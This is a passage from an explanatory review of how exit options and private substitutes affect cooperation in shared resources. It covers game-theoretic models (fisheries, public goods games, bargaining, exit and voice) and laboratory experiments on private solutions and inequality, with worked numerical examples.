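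The number of fishers matters more. Because each must own at least *E*/*G*, the stock must at least double between seasons for two fishers to conserve, and must grow tenfold for ten. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan admit that even doubling may seem worryingly high. Taken literally, the model implies that hardly any group of ordinary size could conserve without rules, whether or not its members could leave, yet many such groups do. The model is therefore better at showing the direction of an exit option's effect than at predicting where conservation will occur.

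The model also leaves out impatience. A fisher who badly needs food this month cares less about next season, which has the same effect as the fish growing more slowly. If this lowered the effective growth factor from 3 to 2.4 for the poorer fisher, his break-even point would rise from 100 to 125, and with 120 he would no longer wait, even though he had nowhere else to go. Poverty and an exit option can therefore lead to the same behaviour, and an observer who sees only the empty bay cannot tell which was the cause.

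The most serious omission is any future beyond the second season, which leaves nobody able to build a reputation or punish a cheat later. Suppose the fishery starts afresh with 100 fish in each two-season round, and a fisher who strips it can never come back and earns 90 elsewhere in each later round. The richer fisher then gains 10 now by stripping it and loses 90 in every later round. He stays if he gives the next round at least a tenth of the weight of the present one, as nearly anybody would.

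This result depends on what he does after he leaves. If there is always another unspoiled bay where nobody has heard of him, he can strip the bay and leave in every round, earning 190 each time instead of 180. Repetition then gives him no reason to stay, however patient he is. So an ordinary job and a supply of fresh fishing grounds are very different exit options, although both could be worth 90 in the two-season model.

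Tarui (2004), in *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options*, built a full model with no last period. In each period a new generation of users arrives, works while young and depends in old age on what the next generation gives it. Because the harvest cannot be stored, the young can severely punish anyone who overfished in his youth by giving him nothing in old age. This threat can keep everyone at the best level of harvesting forever if users are patient and few and the stock is large and grows fast relative to what they can catch.

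In this model, the effect of an outside opportunity depends on its kind. Access to an outside labour market does not make cooperation harder to sustain and may make users better off, but access to product markets can break cooperation and even leave users poorer than before. Inequality matters only through the sharing rule. If each user's share of the harvest is proportional to his effort, differences in productivity do no harm, but if all get equal shares, large enough differences make the best level of harvesting impossible to sustain. Equal division also works poorly in the two-season model, although the two fishers there cannot punish one another and Tarui's users can.

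Small loans to poor villagers can also undermine cooperation in Tarui's model, because they allow people both to harvest more and to produce other things. In the two-fisher condition, a loan can raise both what a user could strip from the resource and what he could earn afterwards. Tarui cites a survey of 147 microcredit organisations in which 12 percent of respondents said that deforestation had increased in the villages where they lent, and 42 percent said that water use had increased. These are the lenders' impressions, and higher water use is not necessarily overuse.

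## Models in which the freedom to leave supports cooperation

In the fishery model, a good exit option made restraint harder to sustain. In other models, the freedom to leave supports cooperation, because people who can refuse to take part are harder to exploit and can bargain for better terms. But in most of these models everyone has the same exit option, so the results may not hold when only the rich can leave.

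### Staying out for a modest payoff

Game theorists often study voluntary upkeep with the public goods game. Each player may put one unit into a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a return factor *r*, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing. In a group of five with *r* = 3, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to its giver. A player therefore earns more by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though each player would gain 2 units if all five contributed and nothing if no one did.

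Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, gave players a third choice, staying out for a fixed payoff that is the same for everyone. This payoff is more than a group of free riders earns and less than a group of contributors does, so with these numbers it could be 1. The model repeatedly draws five people at random from a large population and offers them the game, and people tend to copy those who do better.

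Suppose nearly everyone contributes at first. A free rider in a group with four contributors earns 2.4, while each contributor earns 1.4, so free riding spreads. The pool shrinks, and people leave for the safe payoff of 1. Once most have left, the remaining players meet in small groups. In a group of two, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its giver, so contributing pays even if the other player gives nothing. Contributions recover, more people join, the groups grow, and free riding becomes tempting again. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005), an online tutorial on the model, places the turning point where the typical group becomes smaller than the return factor.

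Free riders still earn more than the contributors in their own group, but contributors can earn more on average across groups because more of them are in groups with many contributors. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a return factor of 5. In the first group, eight contributors earn 3 each and two free riders earn 4 each. In the second, two contributors earn nothing and eight free riders earn 1 each. Across both groups, contributors average 2.4 and free riders 1.6.

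The recovery also depends partly on chance. If everyone has left, the first person willing to contribute has nobody to play with, so she earns the same as those who stay out. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of such models, she is as likely to give up as to be copied.

The freedom to leave makes people only a little richer in this model. Their average payoff over a full cycle is 1, exactly what they would have earned by always staying out. The exit option accounts for the whole improvement over the zero they would get if they had to play and all became free riders. With a return factor of 2 or less, people contribute only in short bursts between long periods in which almost everyone stays out.

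Exit helps contributors more when people interact only with their neighbours. In simulations on a grid with an exit payoff of 1, contributors survived at any return factor above 2, whereas without an exit option they needed a return factor of about 3.9. Contributors typically formed clusters surrounded by free riders, who were surrounded by people who stayed out. Occasionally the contributors broke through the free riders and spread into the areas beyond. Even so, at low return factors the population earned less on average than if nobody had been able to play.

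### When the exit payoff is too large

*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler game motivated by a historical dispute. In the late 1950s, China forced its farmers into communes that they could not leave, and a terrible famine followed. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that losing the right to leave had removed a check on shirking. Other economists disagreed, and the model is not meant to settle what caused the famine.

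In this game, people meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A free rider who meets a cooperator earns between 1 and 2, depending on how strong the temptation is, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two free riders also earn nothing. Anyone can leave for a fixed payoff, and the other player then gets nothing.

If strangers meet only once, everyone ends up leaving, however small the exit payoff, because a small certain gain is better than the risk of exploitation. Exit can help cooperation when pairs meet repeatedly or people have reputations. Free riders then do worse than those who leave, and once the free riders are gone, cooperators do better than those who leave. This works only if the initial share of cooperators is larger than the exit payoff, so with an exit payoff of 0.3, more than 30 percent of the population must start out cooperating.

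On a grid where each person has four neighbours, the outcome depends on the exit payoff. The table gives approximate results when a free rider earns 1.4 from a cooperator.

| Exit payoff | What happens on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Free riders take over |
| Between 0 and 0.49 | Cooperators, free riders and leavers coexist |
| Between 0.49 and 0.52 | Cooperators take over |
| Above 0.52 | Everyone leaves |

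Cooperation therefore does best when the exit option is just below the value at which cooperation collapses. If the option is slightly better than that, leaving spreads so fast that the cooperators disappear before the free riders do. A group that wanted to use exit to support cooperation would have to know very precisely how good its members' alternatives are.

The result also depends on who meets whom. In a random network, the numbers of cooperators, free riders and leavers can swing so widely that the leavers die out. Free riders then take over, even though leaving would give a higher payoff. In a network with a few very well-connected people, those people tend to cooperate, and leavers take over completely only when the exit payoff reaches about 0.91.

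More cooperation can mean a higher share of cooperators or a larger number of them. Shen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an exit option raised the share of cooperators among those who still played but reduced the total number of cooperators. If a canal costs the same to maintain no matter who uses it, nine contributors and three free riders are better than four contributors and no free riders.

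### Leaving a bad partner

When people can choose whom to work with, leaving can also be a penalty. Suppose two farmers share a pump and each gains 50 a year from it. One of them could save 20 this year by skipping his share of the repairs. If his partner would respond by leaving to share a pump with someone else, he would lose 50 a year until he found a new partner, so he has good reason to do the repairs even if nobody can fine him.

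The freedom to leave supports cooperation if the partner who did the repairs can easily find someone else and the one who skipped them cannot. A free rider who can find a new partner the next day loses nothing, like a trawler owner who can always move to a bay where nobody has heard of him.

Partner choice can also restrain powerful people. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of people, typically twenty, who compete over a resource. When two players meet, each decides whether to fight for the resource or yield. They can avoid fights by following a convention, such as the host always yielding to the visitor. But the players are ranked, and if both fight, the higher-ranked one wins a prize and the other gets nothing.

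When players meet at random and the prize is large, the convention breaks down, and the top half of the population always fights while the bottom half always yields. If players can choose whom to visit, the convention survives for most of them, however large the prize, because they learn to avoid those who outrank them. The most powerful player still fights everyone but gets no visitors. Lower-ranked players then earn more than higher-ranked ones because they get more visitors.

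Foley and colleagues also let rank depend on past earnings. A player who rises to the top becomes aggressive, loses visitors, earns less and falls in rank. The player then learns to yield, attracts visitors and rises again. Over time, players spend about equal time at each rank, and long-run inequality disappears. If players are slow to change partners, however, these cycles can last so long that the same players effectively stay on top. Foley and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the rich often get richer in real societies.

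In this model, powerful players are better at winning fights but have no better alternatives than anyone else, and cooperation depends on weaker players being free to avoid them. The model therefore doesn't show that it is safe to let the rich leave. When people share a resource, the weaker ones often lack the freedom to avoid powerful ones, since a farmer can't avoid a bully upstream without giving up the canal's water. If only the bully could afford a well, partner choice would protect the bully instead of the farmer.

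### Leaving to avoid punishment

An exit option can also protect a member who breaks the rules. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models a federation of governments. Each gains if the others keep their markets open but would like to protect its own industries. The governments deter cheating by retaliating when they detect too much of it. Since they cannot observe one another's conduct exactly, they sometimes retaliate by mistake, and retaliation hurts the governments that carry it out as well as those they punish.

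A government that can leave may do so rather than go through a damaging round of retaliation. To keep it in the federation, the others must use milder punishments, which deter less cheating. In Bednar's basic formula, halving the punishment doubles the amount of cheating. In her example with three governments, each withholds one ninth of its full contribution. If the punishment were half as severe, each would withhold two ninths.

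Bednar found that an exit option raises a government's payoff only if it is better than membership. A middling option lowers everyone's payoff, including that of the government that has it, even though that government would never choose it while the federation was working well. As the middling option improves, the federation may become impossible to form or may break up at the first bit of bad luck. She therefore advised members of a worthwhile union to make exit as unattractive as possible.

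*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), which models climate cooperation, supports the same advice. In its numerical example, countries that can leave freely always end up in a coalition of only two. An exit cost of at least 1.424, in the model's units of payoff, removes every country's reason to leave any coalition. To keep the full coalition together, the cost must at least equal what country 4 would gain by leaving. Three of the countries are then better off than under free exit, and country 4 is no worse off.

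These models give different results from the partner-choice models because different people leave. When only members who keep the rules can leave, they can punish rule breakers by leaving, but rule breakers who can leave can avoid punishment. A rich member with a good private substitute could leave for either purpose.

### Bargaining with an exit option

Even a member who does not intend to leave can use an exit option to get better terms. Suppose two parties can produce 100 together, but neither gets anything unless they agree on how to split it. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of predicting such splits, gives each party what it would get without an agreement plus half of the remaining gain, so here each gets 50.

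Now suppose the first party could get 40 elsewhere. An agreement worth 100 then produces 60 more than no agreement, and each party gets 30 of that gain. The first party receives 40 + 30 = 70 and the second receives 30. The agreement still produces the full 100, but its terms favour the party that could leave. If that party's alternative were worth more than 100, no split would persuade it to stay.

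This assumes that the first party would get the 40 whenever talks broke down. If it could get the 40 only by leaving for good, the other party could refuse to offer more than 50, because 50 is already better than 40. In bargaining models where patient parties take turns making offers, such an option matters only if it is worth more than 50. A company that threatens to relocate, as some AI companies do, can demand much more in the first case than in the second.

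Gehlbach's model of exit and voice applies the Nash solution to a leadership and its members. The members can spend resources to organise and bargain together, which is how Gehlbach interprets voice. If they do not organise, the leadership makes a single offer, just good enough to stop them leaving. In the table, the two sides have 100 to divide, and the leadership is assumed to get nothing if the members leave.

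| Members' exit payoff | Offer if they are unorganised | Share if they organise | Gain from organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Members always get more when they have a better exit option, whether or not they organise. But they also gain less from organising, because the leadership already has to offer them a good deal. If organising takes 35 from their payoff, members with no alternative organise and end up with 15, while members who could get 40 by leaving stay silent and accept 40. An exit option strengthens voice for those already organised but can stop others from organising. This is how Gehlbach reconciles Hirschman's fear that exit weakens voice with the observation that governments often listen most to people who can leave.

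A leadership may therefore prefer to leave the exit open. In this example, the leadership keeps 60 while the members have an alternative worth 40. If it took that alternative away, the members would organise and the leadership would keep only 50. Gehlbach concluded that leaders usually want to suppress voice but may or may not want to suppress exit.

In the same example, loyalty can leave loyal people worse off. Suppose attachment reduces the value of leaving from 40 to 20. Organising would now gain the members 40, which exceeds its burden of 35, so they organise and bargain for 60. They speak up more but keep only 25, whereas less loyal members would have received 40 without doing anything. If loyalty instead reduces the burden of organising from 35 to 20, they bargain for 70 and keep 50. In Clark, Golder and Golder's bleaker model, people who show loyalty do so because they are powerless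 to do anything else.

Gehlbach assumes that members organise whenever it is worthwhile. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that recent authors overlook how limits on exit help people to organise. If so, a better exit option weakens voice both by reducing the gain from organising and by making organising harder.

### How mobile taxpayers win a say

The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Donald Lien used similar reasoning in 1985 to explain why European rulers shared power with some of their subjects. Rulers could tax land fairly easily because its owners could not move it. Merchants could hide their goods or send them elsewhere, so rulers had to offer merchants something in return for taxes, such as influence over policy.

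Suppose a king taxes all wealth at 10 percent. Landowners have 2,000 and want a war, while merchants have 1,000 and want peace. The landowners pay 200 whatever he does. The merchants pay 100 in peacetime, but if he went to war they would send half their wealth abroad and pay only 50. Other things being equal, the king does better to listen to the merchants and keep the peace, even though the landowners pay more tax, because only the merchants' payments depend on his choice.

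This helps the landowners if the merchants get a rule against arbitrary seizure that applies to everyone. But if the merchants get a lower tax rate only for themselves and the king still needs the same revenue, the landowners pay the difference.

### If only the rich can leave

Recent models of voluntary participation often still assume that everyone has the same exit payoff. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), both players get the same fixed payoff if either leaves. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) allows people who stay out to help or harm the public good, much as a farmer who leaves a canal might free up water or draw on its seepage, but they all receive the same payoff.

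Hauert and colleagues' cycle depends on this assumption. With a return factor of 3 and groups drawn five at a time, their formula implies that contributors do better than free riders only while more than about 46 percent of the population stays out. If only the richest fifth can afford to leave, groups never become small enough for that to happen. The rich leave and earn 1, while the rest still free ride and earn almost nothing. The rest would do better if they could leave too.

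The bargaining result carries over better, but who benefits depends on whether everyone must get the same terms. Suppose a ruler divides 100 with each of ten unorganised subjects, one of whom could get 40 elsewhere. If the ruler can make separate deals, he gives that subject 40 and the other nine nothing. If he must treat everyone alike, he can retain that subject only by offering all ten 40, which leaves him 600. He does better to offer nothing, lose that subject and keep 900 from the others. If five subjects could leave, offering nothing would leave him only 500, so he would offer all ten 40.

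One subject can protect the others if he is rich enough. Suppose his relationship with the ruler produces 1,000 instead of 100, and he could get 40 percent of that elsewhere. If the ruler offers everyone 40 percent, the ruler keeps 1,140 of the total 1,900. If the ruler offers nothing, the rich subject leaves and the ruler keeps 900. Under a uniform rule, the poorer subjects therefore gain from the rich subject's ability to leave. This supports the uniform rules that many villages use, although such rules can make it harder to keep unequal users in a fishery.

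In *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) model a group in which the value of being on one's own depends on income. Members earn different amounts each period, put part of their income into a common fund and share the fund equally. If anyone fails to pay the agreed amount, the sharing ends permanently. Since the richest member always has the most to gain from breaking the agreement, it lasts only if that member is willing to keep it.

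Suppose two people earn 80 and 20 a year and pool everything, so that each gets 50. If they will always earn these amounts, the richer one does better alone and will not pool, however patient he is. But if they might swap incomes, the agreement insures him against becoming the poorer one. With logarithmic utility (a common formula for aversion to risk) and an even chance of either income each year, he keeps pooling if he values next year at least 73 percent as much as this year. If the chance of swapping is only one in ten a year, he must value next year at least 92 percent as much.

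In this model, the fund moves money between members but produces nothing extra. A canal or a fishery, by contrast, can be worth more to a rich member than acting alone, even if he is certain to stay rich. The result therefore applies best to arrangements that mainly redistribute or insure. It suggests that the rich stay in them because they might need them later, so a private substitute that removes this prospect is a particular danger.

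Unequal exit costs also matter when members want to leave together and build a replacement. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models a board whose members dislike its owner's policy and could found a successor if enough of them left. Suppose each of 100 members loses 20 by staying and would gain 50 from a place on a working successor, which requires at least half of them to leave. The exit cost is 10 for 30 members, 60 for another 40, and 90 for the remaining 30.

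If everyone expects a successor to form, the first 70 leave. Those with a moving cost of 60 lose 10 overall by leaving, compared with 20 by staying. If nobody expects a successor, only the 30 with low moving costs leave, one by one, and the other 70 stay under the policy they dislike. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the same exit options could produce either a working alternative or a slow loss of the most mobile members.

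An outside organisation can determine which of these outcomes occurs by promising in advance to support the successor however many people join. All 70 members then do better by leaving, whatever they expect the others to do. The other 30, who have the highest moving costs, still stay because even with a guaranteed successor they would lose 40 by leaving and only 20 by staying.

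## Laboratory experiments with private substitutes and outside work

The models in the last two sections assume that people choose whatever pays them most. Experimenters can test this by giving volunteers real money and a way out, then changing only how good the way out is. Most of the experiments in this section use a game that Gross and De Dreu introduced in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (2019). They illustrate it with a village facing a flood. The villagers can pool their money for a dam around the whole village, which also protects people who paid nothing. Or each household can build a dam around its own house, which protects nobody else but works whatever the neighbours do. The household dam is a private substitute, which Gross and De Dreu call a private solution.

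### The private-public goods game

Four players receive points that are worth money. Each can put points into a joint pool or a private pool, or keep them. If the joint pool reaches its target, all four keep their unspent points. If it falls short, only players who have reached their private targets keep theirs.

In the first version, each player had 100 points and joint protection cost 160, or 40 each if everyone paid the same. If private protection costs 60, each player keeps 60 when all four pool and 40 when all four protect themselves. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If everyone is paying 40 into the pool, a player who paid less would leave it short and lose everything, and one who switched to private protection would pay 60 instead of 40. If everyone is buying private protection, no player can fund joint protection alone, because it costs 160 and each has only 100.

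The choice therefore depends on how far a player trusts the others. Let *e* be her points, *s* her share of the joint target, *c* the price of private protection and *p* the chance that the pool succeeds if she pays her share. Pooling pays better on average if

*p*(*e* − *s*) ≥ *e* − *c*.

With the numbers above, 60*p* must be at least 40, so *p* must be at least two in three. If private protection cost 80, a chance of one in three would be enough, and if it cost 40, she would have to be certain. This is the stay condition with her doubt about the other members included.

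A player can also free ride by paying nothing and hoping that the others reach 160 without her. But a player who has bought private protection gains nothing from the others' payments. So greed can explain free riding but not buying private protection, while fear of being let down can explain both.

### How cheap private protection has to be

Gross and De Dreu recruited 160 people at Leiden University and divided them into 40 groups for two experiments. In the first, players invested over ten rounds and saw after each round what the others had done. Each group played the game five times, with the price of the private substitute ranging from 40 to 80.

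When private protection cost 80 points, 80 percent of the players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, so that pooling saved nothing, 99 percent protected themselves. On average, groups pooled only if private protection cost more than 68 points, or 1.7 times a player's fair share of the joint target. At that price, a player who cares only about her own earnings needs a 53 percent chance of success to make pooling worthwhile, so the players either doubted one another a good deal or liked being independent. Gross and De Dreu could not separate these motives, because private protection always worked and joint protection could always fail.

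Groups wasted the most points when private protection was moderately priced. When it is very expensive or very cheap, players can guess what the others will do. At middle prices, some players pay for the large dam while others pay for their own protection, and the money in the joint pool can end up protecting nobody. Across all prices, groups could have saved an average of 45 points by pooling efficiently.

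Selfishness did not predict which players bought private protection. In a separate task, players divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave more also put slightly more into the joint pool, but they invested no more or less in private protection. Players who had contributed little when private protection was expensive were no more likely than the others to buy it when it became cheaper. However, everyone in this experiment had the same wealth, so a player who went private left behind only people who could afford to do the same.

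### When only some players can afford it

*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) compared equal and unequal groups of four. In 25 groups, each player received 90 points every round. In another 25, two players received 120 and two received 60. Joint protection cost 180 points in both kinds of group. Players had no private option in one block of ten rounds, and in the other four blocks they could buy private protection for 75, 65, 55 or 45 points.

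The table shows how much different players would keep after buying private protection. The last column applies to unequal groups. It gives the least each poorer player must pay into the pool for it to succeed, assuming the richer players pay no more than private protection would cost them and the two poorer players split the rest.

| Private price | Player with 90 keeps | Player with 120 keeps | Player with 60 keeps | Least each poorer player must pay to the pool |
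|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private option | – | – | – | 0 |
| 75 | 15 | 45 | Cannot afford it | 15 |
| 65 | 25 | 55 | Cannot afford it | 25 |
| 55 | 35 | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| 45 | 45 | 75 | 15 | 45 |

Without a private option, groups reached the joint target 78 percent of the time, and unequal groups did about as well as equal ones. The success rate fell steadily as private protection became cheaper. At prices of 75 and 65, only the richer players could buy it, as in the fishery where only one fisher could leave.

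At the lowest price of private protection, 45, none of the equal groups reached the joint target, but 26 percent of the unequal groups did. Four private purchases at that price cost 180, the same as joint protection, so players in equal groups had no reason to risk pooling their money, and 93 percent of them protected themselves. Pooling didn't lower the total cost for unequal groups either, but it could shift some of that cost from poorer to richer players. If the richer players paid 60 each and the poorer ones 30, the poorer ones would keep 30 each instead of the 15 that private protection would leave them.

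A richer player who cared only about her own earnings would refuse, since she could protect herself for 45, so some of the joint successes probably came from generosity. Gross and colleagues used the same kind of separate task to measure how much players cared about others. They found that richer players who cared more contributed more to the pool, and that the poorer players in their groups earned more as a result.

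The unequal groups did worse than the equal groups, despite their 26 percent rate of joint success. Only 55 percent of their members bought private protection at this price. Even if none of those buyers belonged to a group that succeeded jointly, at least 19 percent of members had no protection and lost everything, compared with only 7 percent in the equal groups. Equal groups were also richer overall when players had a private option.

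Gross and colleagues suggest that richer players also used private protection as a "coercion device" against the poorer ones. Many richer players paid nothing into the pool, and they withdrew more readily when the poorer players were contributing little. The poorer players responded by paying more, particularly at prices of 75 and 65.

The last column of the table shows how much they could gain from such pressure. As the private price falls from 75 to 45, the minimum a poorer player must pay into the pool rises from 15 to 45, although the cost of joint protection and everyone's wealth stay the same. The well owner in the first section could bargain down his canal dues in the same way. But players in this game could not agree on terms before they paid, and the poorer ones often paid into a pool that then failed. They put a larger share of their points into the pool than anyone else and were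 the most likely to lose what they had left.

At private prices of 75 and 65, equal groups learned over ten rounds to pool more often. Unequal groups improved over the rounds only when nobody had a private option.

### The private solution trap in 34 countries

All these players were students in the Netherlands. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with 7,504 students around the world. Each group had two rich players with 120 units and two poor players with 80. Players could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. Joint protection cost 160 units and private protection cost 60.

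The next table shows what could happen in such a group. It includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

| Outcome | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps | Group keeps | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 120 | 80 | 400 | 0.10 |
| All pool 40 percent of their wealth | 72 | 48 | 240 | 0.10 |
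| All pool 40 units | 80 | 40 | 240 | 0.17 |
| All buy private protection | 60 | 20 | 160 | 0.25 |
| Only the rich have protection | 60 | 0 | 120 | 0.50 |

Inequality can therefore grow even if everyone is protected, because a price of 60 takes half of a rich player's wealth and three quarters of a poor player's.

In every country, rich players bought private protection more often than poor players did (62.1 percent versus 32.0 percent overall). The rich had more to lose if the pool failed, so they need not have been more selfish. If everyone's share is 40, a rich player keeps 80 if the pool succeeds and 60 if she buys protection, so she needs to be 75 percent sure the pool will succeed before relying on it. A poor player keeps 40 or 20, so he needs to be only 50 percent sure.

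Rich players put 31.3 percent of their wealth into the joint pool, and poor players put in 39.8 percent of theirs. The rich gave slightly more units, 37.6 against 31.8. Before the game, the players said that a fair contribution would be 42.7 percent from the rich and 40.3 percent from the poor. Contributions at that level would have raised about 167 units per group, enough to reach the target. The average group raised about 139, and nearly all of the difference came from the rich giving less than the players had called fair.

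*When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports an earlier experiment in which rich players were also reluctant to give up their wealth, but poor players contributed considerably more than they thought fair, which was crucial to their groups' success. In the 34 countries, poor players contributed roughly the fair share and did not make up for the rich players' low contributions.

Still, 1,151 of the 1,876 groups, about 61 percent, reached the joint target. Across the whole experiment, 15.7 percent of poor players and 6.4 percent of rich players ended up with neither kind of protection and lost everything. All of them were in the 725 groups that missed the target, where they made up about 41 percent of the poor players and 17 percent of the rich players.

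Malthouse and colleagues call this combination the private solution trap: people who can afford private solutions buy them, groups fail to provide the cheaper joint solution, and inequality grows. But much of the loss came from poor coordination. The average group kept 86 of a possible 240 units, when it would have kept 160 if everyone had ignored the pool and bought private protection. In 917 of the 1,151 groups that reached the joint target, at least one player had also bought private protection, which turned out to be unnecessary. Groups with no private purchases kept about 167 units on average, those with three kept 54, and those with four kept 76. As in Leiden, groups did worse when players mixed strategies than when they agreed on the less efficient one.

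The reported Gini coefficient rose from 0.10 to 0.71, and inequality rose in every country. The increase is clear, but the final figure is hard to interpret. In a group of four, the formula that gives 0.10 at the start cannot give more than 0.75, even if one player ends up with everything. An average of 0.71 would therefore mean that one player held nearly all the wealth in most groups. That is hard to reconcile with the 1,151 groups in which everyone kept whatever they had not spent, so the final figure may have come from a different formula. Malthouse and colleagues compare it with South Africa's 0.63, but inequality among four students after a 40-minute game is barely comparable to inequality in a country.

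They also tested whether people hold on to wealth more tightly when they have earned it. In some groups, the two players who did best at adding up numbers became rich. In others, a lottery decided, and in a third set, players knew only that one of these two methods had been used. The source of wealth made almost no difference. The share of players who made private purchases ranged from 46.8 percent when wealth was earned to 47.3 percent when its origin was uncertain, and rates of joint success did not differ significantly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* had reported more success in groups that did not know why some players were rich, but this advantage did not appear in the larger experiment.

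The players' views of a fair contribution varied with the source of their wealth, but their behaviour did not. Malthouse and colleagues think that once the game began, players paid more attention to what others did than to whether anyone deserved their money. If so, reminding rich people of their luck is unlikely to change their behaviour much in a lasting relationship.

The odds of reaching the joint target were 11 percent higher for each extra unit that a group contributed in the first round, and 56 percent higher for each extra player who tended to contribute more after the others had done so. These are correlations, and groups that start well may contain more trusting people. But they fit the idea that players choose the private option when they doubt the others will contribute, and that an early contribution can reduce that doubt.

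Students also bought private protection less often in countries where earlier surveys found that people value harmony, and more often where the surveys found that people accept hierarchy or admire mastery over their surroundings. Malthouse and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Neither trust nor income inequality explained the differences between countries.

### Fines, outsiders and bans

Players who can see that they would all be better off pooling might try to make one another do it. In their second experiment, Gross and De Dreu let players fine each other after every round. For each fine, the punisher lost one point and the target lost three. Such fines usually raise contributions in ordinary public goods games.

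Here fines made groups more likely to reach the joint target but left them poorer overall. Players who paid more than their share mostly fined those who were buying private protection, and those players fined them back. Neither side fined free riders much, and free riding did not fall. Ignoring the free riders made some sense, because on average they still put more into the pool than the players buying private protection did.

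The punishers in this game had more power than neighbours usually have, because they could reduce the earnings of someone with private protection as easily as anyone else's. The farmers on the canal could take nothing away from the man with the well. Even so, the punishers lost more from the feuds than they gained from better cooperation.

Gross and colleagues also paid 61 outsiders a flat fee to decide how all four members of a group should spend their points. After each block of ten rounds, the players voted on whether an outsider's decision should replace their own choices in the last round. In the unequal groups, 51 percent of the poorer players voted for this, compared with 37 percent of the richer ones. A proposal needed a majority, so the two poorer players could not pass it alone, and groups handed over the decision only 30 percent of the time.

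The outsiders chose joint protection more often than the groups did, and their choices would have considerably narrowed the gap between rich and poor. Richer players therefore had good reason to vote against them. Almost half of the poorer players also voted against them, though their reasons are less obvious. They had to vote without knowing what any outsider had decided, because they learned this only at the end of the experiment.

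A more direct remedy is to remove the private option. Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, found that groups were often willing to abolish private solutions, and that doing so increased support for the joint solution and reduced inequality. The richer fisher in the two-season model would have gained from being able to promise not to leave, and a ban lets everyone make that promise at once. Bednar's advice to federations was similar.

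However, Gross and Böhm found that support for restrictions fell as private solutions became more affordable. Figures from the earlier Leiden game with unequal wealth may explain why. In that game, groups without a private option succeeded 78 percent of the time. If everyone pays 45 into the pool under a ban, a player with 120 points can expect to keep 78 percent of her remaining 75, or about 58. If private protection costs 65, buying it would leave her 55, so she should support the ban. If the price falls to 55, she would keep 65 by buying it, so she should oppose the ban. A player with 60 points should still support the ban at that price, because he would keep only 5 by protecting himself but could expect about 12 under the ban.

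Richer members therefore turn against a ban first. Members agree to a ban most easily when private protection is so expensive that few would buy it anyway, and less easily as more of them are tempted to leave. A ban may also be harder to enforce outside a laboratory. An experimenter can remove the private option from the screen, but the farmers on the canal would have to stop a neighbour from digging a well on his own land.

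### Better-paid work and a Colombian forest

In all of these games, the exit option is a substitute for what the group provides. Work elsewhere can also draw people away from using the resource. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2002), in *Economic inequality and burden-sharing in the provision of local environmental quality*, tested this with 120 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia. Most of the villagers had known each other for years, and they depended on local forests, water or fisheries much like the resource in the game.

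In each round, each member of an eight-person group divided eight months between collecting firewood and paid work. Cutting wood washes soil into the river, so each month in the forest made the water worse for all eight. In ten groups, everyone could earn 30 a month. In the other five, two players could earn 60 and six could earn 20, which gives the same average.

The wages determine what a purely self-interested player would do. Suppose the group spends 48 months in the forest in total. In the model's units, another month then lowers each player's payoff by 48 because the water gets worse. The wood from that month is worth 97 to someone who has collected none, about 78 to someone who has spent six months in the forest and about 72 after eight. A player with a wage of 30 stops at six months, where the wood is worth what he loses in water and wages. A player with a wage of 20 stays for all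 eight, because the wood is still worth about 72 and he loses 68. A player with a wage of 60 does not go at all, because she would lose 108 in the first month for wood worth 97.

Both kinds of group would therefore spend 48 months in the forest if everyone were selfish. A selfish player counts only the 48 she loses herself, not the same loss to each of the other seven. If the members of an equal group wanted to maximize their combined earnings, each would spend only one month there and earn more than four times as much.

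The groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. They then had five minutes of discussion between rounds, in which they could say anything as long as they didn't make threats or promise payments. The table shows the averages for the last three rounds analysed in each stage. The last column gives the number of months that would have earned a player the most, given what the others in the group did.

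| Players | Months in the forest without talk | Months in the forest with talk | Most profitable number with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Wage of 20 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Equal wage of 30 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

The players with better-paid work used the forest less, as the theory predicts. The unequal groups also used it less on average than the equal groups, with 2.9 months of use per player by the end compared with 3.6, although selfish players would have used it equally in both.

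The low-wage players were responsible for much of this. They could have earned the most by spending all eight months in the forest, but they spent only three. By the end they were giving up about 139 points a round, while the high-wage players gave up about 19. In the last silent rounds, the high-wage players had held back only as much as was in their own interest.

Comparing the reductions in months is a little unfair to the high-wage players, whose most profitable choice was only 3.9 months in the forest, so they could not have cut it by five. But they also gave up a smaller proportion of their most profitable time in the forest once they could talk, about 36 percent compared with about 62 percent for the low-wage players.

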